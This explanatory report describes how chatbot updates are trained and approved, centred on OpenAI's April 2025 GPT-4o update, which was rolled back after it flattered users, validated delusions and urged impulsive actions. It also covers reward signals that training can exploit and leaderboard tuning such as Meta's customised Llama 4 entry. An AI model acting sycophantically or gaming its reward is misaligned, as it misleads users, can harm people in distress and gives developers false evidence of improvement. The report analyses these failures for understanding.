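# User feedback and expert judgement in decisions to release AI model updates

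## How a chatbot update is trained, tested and approved

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a chat interface to a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. The developer periodically updates the chatbot by replacing this model with a newer version, usually under the same product name. Users may notice only that the answers are shorter or warmer, or that the chatbot is better at arithmetic. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in the twelve months after May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness.

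Before each release, the developer has to decide whether the new version is better than the old one. The evidence includes feedback from people who have tried it (their ratings, their choices between answers, and how often they came back), automated tests, and the opinions of staff and outside specialists who have used the model. These sources can conflict. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that test users liked and some expert testers thought was "off", and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's subsequent account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is the fullest public description of how such updates are made. Other developers follow similar procedures. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, a newsletter essay on the episode, calls these checks standard practice and estimates that they yield hundreds of separate signals before a release.

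### From base model to release candidate

Every update starts from a base model. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains the first stage of training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At first the model fills the gap more or less at random. Training on millions of sentences adjusts its weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output, until it produces likely words such as "right" or "around". The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a usable assistant. Later stages of training, which developers call post-training, turn it into one. Each of the GPT-4o updates involved new post-training.

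Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers from humans or existing models. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's responses to prompts and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A score used this way is called a reward signal. OpenAI combines several, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The Spec is partly a target, and according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it is usually up to three months ahead of the models' actual behaviour.

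People cannot score every response in a training run, so developers train a second model, a reward model, to predict what they would say. In the most common design the reward model gives each answer a number, r, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for the social chatbots that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference version, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

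The relative weight of the reward signals can determine which behaviour training rewards more. In an invented example, a user asks for comments on a business plan, and two possible answers are scored for accuracy and user approval. A frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.80 to 0.74. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.70, even though accuracy still has the larger weight and nobody has told the model to flatter.

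The fault in that second answer is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users in ways that sacrifice truth or the users' interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. A model can be sycophantic without lying. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) imagines a user who asks for an opinion on a haiku that lacks the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. Under the spec's rule against sycophancy, the answer can praise the poem's vivid image only if it also mentions the syllables.

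An update usually combines several changes. OpenAI's teams test many small adjustments to training independently, then combine them into a single model, which becomes the candidate for release. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) found from interviews with staff that engineers working on the April 2025 update made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Other developers combine finished models instead of training adjustments, as in the last stage of the pipeline in *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025). Either way, the combined model needs its own tests, because side effects too small to notice in each part can add up.

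### What users supply

"User feedback" covers several kinds of data, which differ in who provides them and in how much thought went into them.

| Signal | Who supplies it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of a single answer (thumbs-up, thumbs-down, heart) | The few users who choose to click | A verdict on that answer, with no alternative to compare |
| Pairwise choice | Users who see two answers side by side; also paid annotators | Which answer is better, but not by how much |
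| Engagement metric | Everyone who uses the product, without any deliberate judgement | Whether, how often or how much people use it |

The first two are explicit ratings, which users give deliberately but rarely. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart. Engagement data is plentiful but harder to interpret, since a person may return to a chatbot because it solved their problem or because it didn't. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats a return as a sign that the product is useful.

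Annotators' choices feed the same kind of reward model as user feedback, but annotators work to guidelines and often judge conversations that someone else had. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, as users normally do when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Schulman also called the question understudied. Meta's team made annotators' preferences the main reward for its social chatbots because data on user behaviour stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

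### The four checks

OpenAI described four kinds of check on a finished candidate, as they stood in May 2025.

Offline evaluations score the candidate's answers to fixed sets of prompts, without live users. OpenAI's evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the results as a proxy for how useful the model would be. A score may come from a known right answer, a simple rule or another language model acting as judge. Meta's team, for example, measures the share of answers that contain emojis and uses a language model to flag answers with a preachy tone. The prompts need not resemble ordinary use. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) points out that OpenAI picks conversations likely to provoke bad answers for its mental-health tests, so the failure rates are far higher than in everyday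 traffic.

In expert testing, experienced staff talk at length with the new model before launch and give qualitative opinions of how it behaves. OpenAI informally calls this a "vibe check", and it is meant to catch what automated tests and live experiments miss. The testers know the Model Spec well, but OpenAI concedes that their judgements are partly a matter of taste.

Safety evaluations tested whether the candidate met a minimum standard. Most covered direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone seeking help with a crime. OpenAI also tested the model's answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. For potentially frontier models, meaning those near the limit of what AI can do, it added tests for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also added red teaming for these models, in which people inside and outside the company try to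 make the model misbehave.

The last check is a small A/B test, a live experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. OpenAI ran it only after the safety checks, and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Meta's version shows the mechanics. Nie and colleagues typically send 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one for a week, then compare two engagement metrics. Breadth is the average share of the test's time periods in which a user was active; depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all. The result is a percentage lift:

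lift = 100 × (average in the new group / average in the current group − 1).

If people with the current model are active on an average of 2.0 days of the week and people with the new one on 2.1, the lift in breadth is 5%. Because people are assigned to the models at random, it is reasonable to credit the new model with the difference. The test doesn't show why people came back, and a week is too short to measure effects that build up over months.

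Of these checks, OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as blocking, meaning that a failure stopped the release. Even among these, it used the tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. Decision-makers could still delay a release over a poor offline score or a tester's concerns, but no rule required them to, and personality problems did not formally block a launch. OpenAI has since changed this. Meta similarly required its social chatbots to pass automated safety evaluation and a red-team review before deployment.

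### Three kinds of expert

Model designers ran OpenAI's vibe checks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify them as the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone. They know how earlier versions answered and how the company wants the next one to answer, so they are well placed to notice when something has changed. They have no special knowledge of how a change in tone affects a person in distress.

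Safety staff start from a list of harms and look for ways the model could contribute to them. In May 2025, their findings carried the most formal weight, but only for the harms on that list.

OpenAI consults outside clinicians for their knowledge of patients. Its network includes nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, and by October 2025 more than 170 of them had helped with its work on mental health. They wrote model answers, rated the safety of responses from different models and advised on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental-health situations, and agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. This work is slower and more structured than a vibe check, and much of it is done before any particular launch, to produce training material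 or new offline evaluations.

Some researchers use "expert" more loosely. Han and colleagues apply it to the paid annotators whose preferences train ordinary reward models. These annotators are practised at applying guidelines, but nobody asks them whether to release a model.

### Decision and rollout

People then weigh the test results. OpenAI described no formula for doing so in May 2025, and none is needed when the checks agree. The chosen model is then released in stages. The April 2025 update began reaching users on a Thursday and had reached all of them by Friday. Staff then spent two days monitoring early usage and feedback.

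If something is wrong with an update, the developer can respond most quickly by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. This does not change the model's weights. A rollback, which returns users to an earlier version, took OpenAI about 24 hours on that occasion because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

Release also starts the next round of data collection. Meta's team builds new training sets from conversations with the model it has just deployed. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training.

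### The same clicks in training and at release

User feedback therefore enters the process at two points. It can be a reward signal in reinforcement learning, where it changes the model, and it is later evidence about the updated model when the developer decides whether to release it.

Thumbs-up clicks can reasonably be used either to train a model or to test it, but using them for both causes a problem. Suppose people give a thumbs-up sometimes because an answer helped them and sometimes because it pleased them. Training on thumbs-ups makes both sorts of answer more common. An A/B test that counts thumbs-ups will then show an improvement, whichever sort contributed more. The result is still good evidence that users like the new model, but it is much weaker evidence that the model serves them better, because training selected for the same quantity that the test measures.

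Developers sometimes plan to use reward models for both training and evaluation. Han and colleagues use one reward model, which predicts heart reactions, both to train the chatbot and to screen new versions before release. Nie and colleagues also train with reward models, then use reward models offline to estimate how often the new version's answers beat the old one's. Successful versions usually won between 50% and 65% of these comparisons. The twelfth version won 70.7% on prompts from user traffic, apparently the best result yet, but did badly in the live A/B test, where breadth rose by 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. The team had kept the training and evaluation conversations strictly separate, but this offers little protection when the same reward model is used for both, or when the evaluating model has learned from the same preferences. The A/B test exposed the problem by measuring engagement,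 which the reward model predicted only imperfectly.

OpenAI's A/B test was a less independent check in April 2025, because the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test also counted such ratings. It is unclear how new it was to train on this data. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, presents such ratings as an ordinary part of shaping a model's behaviour. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison took OpenAI's later account to mean that thumbs data had never influenced the model in this way before, which surprised him (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

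The other three checks did not depend on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But offline evaluations find only the faults they test for, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy at the time. Its safety evaluations tested mostly for misuse by malicious users. A model that flattered well-meaning users could pass both and also do well with the public in the A/B test, so the expert testers were the only people in the process likely to object.

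## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which by OpenAI's count had 500 million weekly users. The version in use at the start of April dated from 27 March, and staff called it GG. In its release notes, OpenAI described GG as more intuitive and collaborative than before, better at following detailed instructions, and better at writing code that compiles and runs. The public seemed to like it too. Willison (2025) noted on the day of GG's release that it had just taken second place on LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's choices between two anonymous answers.

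In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose November 2025 New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that the company did not see how widespread disturbing conversations were. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

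### Choosing HH

Engineers wanted the April update to make GPT-4o better at science, coding and less definable qualities such as intuition. They were also working on memory, which lets ChatGPT carry details about a user from one conversation to the next. They built many versions, and a handful passed the intelligence and safety tests and went on to live A/B testing. One of these, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

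Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He had worked at Dropbox and Instacart before joining OpenAI in 2022 to help develop products, and he wanted metrics to guide that work. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Turley recalls that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

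HH still had to go through a vibe check by the Model Behavior team. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy, but OpenAI still released HH.

### Release and rollback

HH began reaching users on 24 April and had reached all of them by the next day, when Altman announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI's more modest release notes listed better problem-solving in science and mathematics, better choices about when to save a memory, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", meant to make the model more proactive. Neowin (2025) reported that the update was available only in ChatGPT and not through the API, the interface that lets outside developers run a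 model from their own software. GG had been available through the API from its first day. Outsiders could therefore try HH by hand but could not easily run large automated tests on it.

Over the weekend, users posted many screenshots of ChatGPT's absurd praise on social media. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". In a Reddit post described by VentureBeat (2025), the chatbot called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. The blogger Tim Urban said he felt "like Mark Twain" after pasting in some chapters of a manuscript.

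Some of the exchanges were more worrying. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, describes a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". GPT-4o answered, "That's incredibly powerful." It praised another user, who was pretending to have paranoid delusions, for their clarity and self-trust. People shared these screenshots because they were extreme, and some had deliberately provoked the model, so the screenshots show how HH could respond but not how often it responded that way. OpenAI later confirmed that, besides flattering users, HH had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

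By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH, and late that night it edited the system prompt as a stopgap. Willison (2025) compared the prompts from before and after the change, which an outsider had extracted. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, described the edit as a fix for a system message that had had unintended effects. But OpenAI later confirmed that the line about vibes was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

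The rollback began on Monday 28 April, while the teams responsible for ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room at the San Francisco headquarters to work out what had happened. On Tuesday afternoon Altman said that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow. Lambert says the whole episode lasted about three and a half days.

### The training cause

In its first explanation, published on 29 April, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, answered questions on Reddit hours after the rollback. According to VentureBeat, she said the sycophancy was unintentional and acknowledged that giving too much weight to signals such as thumbs-ups had been a mistake.

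OpenAI published a more specific account on 2 May. HH combined several candidate improvements that had each looked beneficial alone. They included fresher training data, changes to memory and changes to the use of user feedback, among them the new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

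OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measured or how much weight it had, but several changes could each pass a test alone and still fail together. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.10 points higher than a flattering one. The new thumbs reward cuts that lead by 0.06, and a separate change to the training data cuts it by 0.05. An engineer who tests each change alone will find that training still favours the frank answer, by 0.04 points with the first change and 0.05 with the second. With both changes in place, the flattering answer leads by 0.01, so training favours flattery.

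Lambert infers that OpenAI had probably trained a reward model to predict the thumbs ratings. Because each click rates one answer rather than comparing two, the simplest version would predict the chance of a thumbs-up as σ(r), where r is the model's score for that answer. Lambert thinks people mostly click thumbs-down out of frustration, and has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up.

Lambert suspects that this reward model was too easy to exploit, since reinforcement learning given several rewards "will always hillclimb on the simplest one". "Always" is too strong, because the result also depends on how the rewards are weighted, but the general point is sound. A model can add praise to almost any answer, whereas it must become more capable to solve more of the difficult physics problems. If both raise the total reward, training is likely to increase praise first.

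The evidence for this explanation is weaker than its detail suggests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI staff examined what went into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, whereas the May account attributes the problem to a combination of changes. The two accounts are compatible, since both include user feedback, but they differ on whether the thumbs reward would have caused trouble without the other changes. Retraining the same model without that reward and comparing the two versions would test this directly, but neither of OpenAI's statements reports such an experiment.

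### What the checks reported

The results of the four checks on HH, as OpenAI and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them, were as follows.

| Check | Result for HH | What the check left open |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including the tests of behaviour | Whether the model was sycophantic, which no release test measured |
| Expert testing | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off; some were concerned about its tone and style | How often the problem occurred and how much it mattered |
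| Safety evaluations | Among the highest scores of the many candidates | Whether the model could harm well-meaning users by agreeing with them |
| A/B test | Users preferred the answers and were more likely to return daily | Why they preferred them |

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the update. It had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance and mirroring (a model's habit of reflecting the user back), but had not made them part of the release process. According to the Times, it was also working on sycophancy tests. Some AI experts were astonished that it did not already have one, as its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

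OpenAI's Model Spec, which Nolan quotes, also already included a rule that the assistant should be a firm sounding board and not "a sponge that doles out praise" when users ask for criticism. OpenAI explains the gap by saying that people had only recently begun to use ChatGPT so much for deeply personal advice, and that this use had not been a primary focus. That explains some of the neglect, but not the soggy cereal cafe example, since people had been asking chatbots to assess their ideas from the beginning.

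It is less certain that a test would have stopped the release. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agreed that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but asked what the tests would have shown. A sycophancy score has no natural cutoff, so if HH had scored somewhat worse than GG, someone would still have had to decide whether the difference outweighed the improvements elsewhere.

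### Why the positive signals won

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite positive evaluations and A/B test results. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The people who made this choice expected a fairly subtle update, and no rule required them to stop for a tester's doubts. Such doubts were also common. Lambert points out that AI developers often encounter models that feel odd, and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one. Many programmers, for example, thought Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was worse than its predecessor, but its faults were minor. Researchers also build their careers on improving measurable scores, so they are inclined to trust a measurement over a hunch.

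An A/B test can make that inclination look like simple rigour. OpenAI has not published the size of its test or of the gains, but an invented example gives the idea. Suppose 100,000 people use the old model and another 100,000 use the new one, and 50% of the first group return the next day against 51% of the second. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

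√(0.50 × 0.50 / 100,000 + 0.51 × 0.49 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0022,

or about 0.22 percentage points. The observed gain of one point is more than four times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A few testers who feel uneasy cannot offer anything comparable. But even a far larger test would not show why people came back.

OpenAI's only evidence about sycophancy was the testers' doubts. The good offline scores seemed to corroborate the A/B test, but they did not measure sycophancy.

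The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, compared the loud public complaints about HH, which test users had liked, to the backlash against New Coke, the reformulated Coca-Cola of 1985 that did well in taste tests. Piper suggested that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons, but that people come to hate flattery when it is everywhere. This explanation fits OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback, but it fits the return data less well, because people who came back to HH every day had used it repeatedly and still came back more. Perhaps the test was too short for them to tire of it.

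The complaints may also have come from an unrepresentative group. The Times attributes them to OpenAI's "most vocal users", and Jang said that some people had enjoyed the model's outgoing personality, especially for brainstorming and design. Most users may have liked HH, or hardly noticed the change, until OpenAI withdrew it. If so, the A/B test measured their preferences correctly, and OpenAI's mistake was to treat those preferences as enough reason to release the model.

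Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because of the reaction. Lambert disagrees, partly because the people who train model behaviour at the leading companies say they give no thought to keeping users hooked. The Times's reporting on Turley's metrics complicates this defence but doesn't refute it. The people who train a model and the people who choose which version to release can have different priorities, and OpenAI was still setting targets for daily users later that year. OpenAI could have chosen HH without anyone wanting flattery, because the company favoured versions that brought people back, and HH did.

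### Whether anyone had named the problem

OpenAI and three of its employees disagree about what the testers noticed. In its May account, OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel about sycophancy.

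How harshly one should judge the decision depends on what the decision-makers heard. If they heard only that HH felt slightly off, they had little to investigate, but if they heard that it flattered people, staff could have checked that specific claim before launch, for instance by giving HH and GG the same bad business plans and counting how often each pointed out the flaws. In that case, the decision-makers would also have known that the fault broke a rule in the Model Spec.

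Both accounts could be literally true. A conversation on Slack may never have become part of the formal test results. A tester could also have accurately described over-the-top praise as a problem of tone without using the word "sycophancy". OpenAI conceded in the same passage that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The Times reports that the Slack channel existed before the launch decision but gives no date for it.

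Both accounts may be biased. OpenAI wrote within days of the rollback, when memories were fresh, but it was explaining its own mistake and had an interest in making the problem seem hard to foresee. The employees spoke months later, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. They already knew the outcome, so they may have remembered a vague unease as a clear warning. Even so, three people are unlikely to be wrong about whether a Slack channel existed. Some members of Model Behavior probably recognised the problem, but their warning had probably become vaguer by the time it reached whoever approved the launch, if it reached them at all. Neither account names the person who approved it.

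### The return to GG

On 29 April OpenAI told users that they were back on an earlier version "with more balanced behavior". That version, GG, was also sycophantic. Altman had already written on X that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify GG as one of them. OpenAI chose GG over an older version to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating.

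GG's faults make HH's harder to explain. OpenAI said it added the thumbs reward in the April update. If so, that reward cannot have made the March version sycophantic. Either something else in OpenAI's training encouraged flattery, or the company was already using feedback in some other form, as its first statement seems to imply. In both cases, removing the new reward would have fixed only part of the problem. Fortune (2025) reported just after the rollback that experts saw no easy fix and considered sycophancy an industry-wide problem.

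GG was also a poor baseline. The A/B test presumably compared HH with GG, so it could show only the effect of moving from a somewhat sycophantic model to a more sycophantic one. Testers who knew GG well would also have noticed mainly what had changed. A company that judges each version against the last can drift far from its own rules through a series of small changes, and a rollback undoes only one of them.

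Keeping GG was a decision much like the one to launch HH. OpenAI again had to weigh measurable gains against a fault in the model's personality, by then widely known as sycophancy. There was a reasonable case for keeping GG. Many people relied on ChatGPT for technical work, GG was apparently less sycophantic than HH, and returning to a still older version would have meant another abrupt change. But OpenAI's two statements give no sycophancy score for either version, so outsiders cannot tell how much less sycophantic GG was.

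### What one case can establish

The case is strong evidence that this kind of failure can happen. OpenAI had four kinds of check, yet it released a model that broke the company's published rules, after some of its testers had expressed doubts. OpenAI admitted this against its own interest, and its employees separately told the Times that performance metrics had outweighed the vibe check. The evidence about the release decision is therefore stronger than the evidence about what went wrong in training, which rests on OpenAI's early assessment and some informed guesses.

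HH is famous because testers' doubts proved justified, so it is a poor guide to how often experts' doubts turn out to be right. An estimate would also need to include releases that testers doubted but that turned out fine, and bad releases that they let through, which may include GG. The March release notes quote unnamed early testers who thought GG understood people's intentions better, and mention no concern about flattery.

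HH's sycophancy was also unusually easy to notice. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, said people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". Testers and the public might both have missed subtler flattery.

The case also does not establish that HH caused particular harms. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, but the harms the reporters describe continued through the spring and summer.

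Some of the most serious cases began before HH's general release. Adam Raine, a California teenager, started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April, less than three weeks before the rollback statement, as Lawdragon (2026) notes. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o confirmed a man's belief that he was Jesus Christ. According to the complaint, he pleaded with the chatbot for help on 28 March, the day after GG came out.

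Such cases may provide a good deal of evidence about GPT-4o as a whole. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states cited the sycophancy of OpenAI's models in lawsuits in October 2026. Showing that HH in particular was to blame would require conversations from the days when it was in use and a way to estimate how GG would have answered the same people.

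## Other releases where users and experts disagreed

OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on its users' choices long before the April 2025 update, and some of its staff had warned against relying on those choices too much. Over the following year, it faced further disagreements about GPT-4o's replacement and retirement, and about its own growth targets. Meta and Facebook have made comparable decisions. Anthropic's users have twice complained of real faults that the company's tests had missed.

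### Training on side-by-side choices

A Wall Street Journal article syndicated by the Greek newspaper To Vima reported that OpenAI's researchers collected millions of users' choices between two answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on them. An earlier Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), gives the method's internal name, "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. A person who worked on it told the Journal that OpenAI trained a language model to share users' preferences, and could then put it into an algorithm and "max out the score". Such a model is a reward model trained on the preferences of users instead of those of paid annotators.

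Prerelease versions of GPT-4o with a lot of this training did little better on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But when the company put an anonymous version on LM Arena, the public voting site, it did far better than expected. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024 and topped the leaderboard with record scores. Staff credited it with large increases in daily active users, which one called a "wow" bump.

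Many people use ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting an email, and a test of scientific reasoning can't measure the quality of the draft. The flat test scores therefore did not prove that users were wrong to prefer the new versions, but did make it unlikely that better reasoning explained the preference.

Some employees warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept using them in later updates because GPT-4o was so successful with users. Schechner and colleagues don't say how many employees objected or what evidence they had. Unlike the testers who doubted HH, these employees objected to a training method rather than one finished model, so a vibe check or an A/B test could not have settled the disagreement.

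LUPO may also explain why GG, the March version, was sycophantic before OpenAI added the thumbs reward. OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on pairwise choices since before its launch, and if people often pick the more flattering of two answers, this training would have encouraged flattery in every version. Schechner and colleagues blame GPT-4o's sycophancy partly on a shift towards user feedback, but they cite no experiment that tests this.

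### LM Arena as a target

LM Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, calculates its scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their comparisons. Developers advertise their scores, so they have a reason to train for votes.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, which Willison reproduces, said that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LM Arena, enough for second place. This was different from the version people could download. LM Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised "to optimize for human preference". The Decoder (2025) reports that the customised version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The customised version fell to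 fifth place when LM Arena adjusted for style, and the standard version came 32nd.

A reviewer who read the published comparisons for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was baffled that voters consistently preferred answers that were often incorrect and too wordy. That is only one person's impression, but the two versions of Llama 4 ranked second and 32nd despite sharing a name and presumably most of their training, so tuning for votes probably caused much of the gap.

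*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed two million Arena comparisons covering 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the release of Llama 4. Google, OpenAI and Amazon had also tested models privately, and LM Arena let such companies choose which results to publish. Publishing only the best result inflates scores even if every variant is equally good, because some will do well by luck. The best of 27 equally good variants will score about two standard errors too high on average. If the standard error is 10 points, that is a gain of 20 points, which raises the predicted win rate against an equal rival from 50% to 53%.

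Developers can also train on data from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test set of Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LM Arena disputed some of their numbers but accepted other criticisms. The selection effect does not depend on the disputed numbers, because it follows from publishing only the best of several noisy scores.

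### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It validated users less and was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. Mental-health specialists later judged it safer. In October the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental-health problems and gave advice suited to particular conditions. It still failed to notice harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises but still handled feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly.

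Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that furious users filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit with complaints almost immediately. One user wrote, in a post that received 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". Three days after GPT-5's launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Altman also admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake.

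Users also complained about GPT-5 for reasons other than warmth, so not every complaint should be counted as support for sycophancy. OpenAI had removed several models at once without warning, which disrupted some people's work, and others suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper models. Altman responded to these complaints too, by raising limits on the use of GPT-5's reasoning mode and promising to show which model had answered. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers wanted more time to move creative work to the new model and also preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

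OpenAI reversed itself twice in four months, each time within days of a launch. Users complained that HH was too flattering and that GPT-5 was too cold. Both times, the users who complained were much more visible than those who were satisfied.

GPT-5 includes a router that decides whether a question goes to a fast model or a slower one that reasons for longer. OpenAI says it continuously trains the router on how often users switch models, which responses they prefer, and whether answers are correct.

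### Growth targets in late 2025

OpenAI's staff had long treated growing usage as a sign that the model was improving. One employee told The Information that in earlier years usage had surged after every big upgrade. But several employees said that in 2025 most users no longer seemed to care whether the model had become smarter. Usage was therefore becoming a weaker indicator of capability during a period when the company was relying on it more.

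In October Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore make ChatGPT friendlier again.

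The company became more worried in November, when Google's Gemini 3 overtook its models on LM Arena. In early December, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks to improve ChatGPT. His memo called for "better use of user signals" and gave reaching the top of LM Arena as an example. According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback and could now benefit from it. The company told them it had changed its training to keep feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced feedback against expert review.

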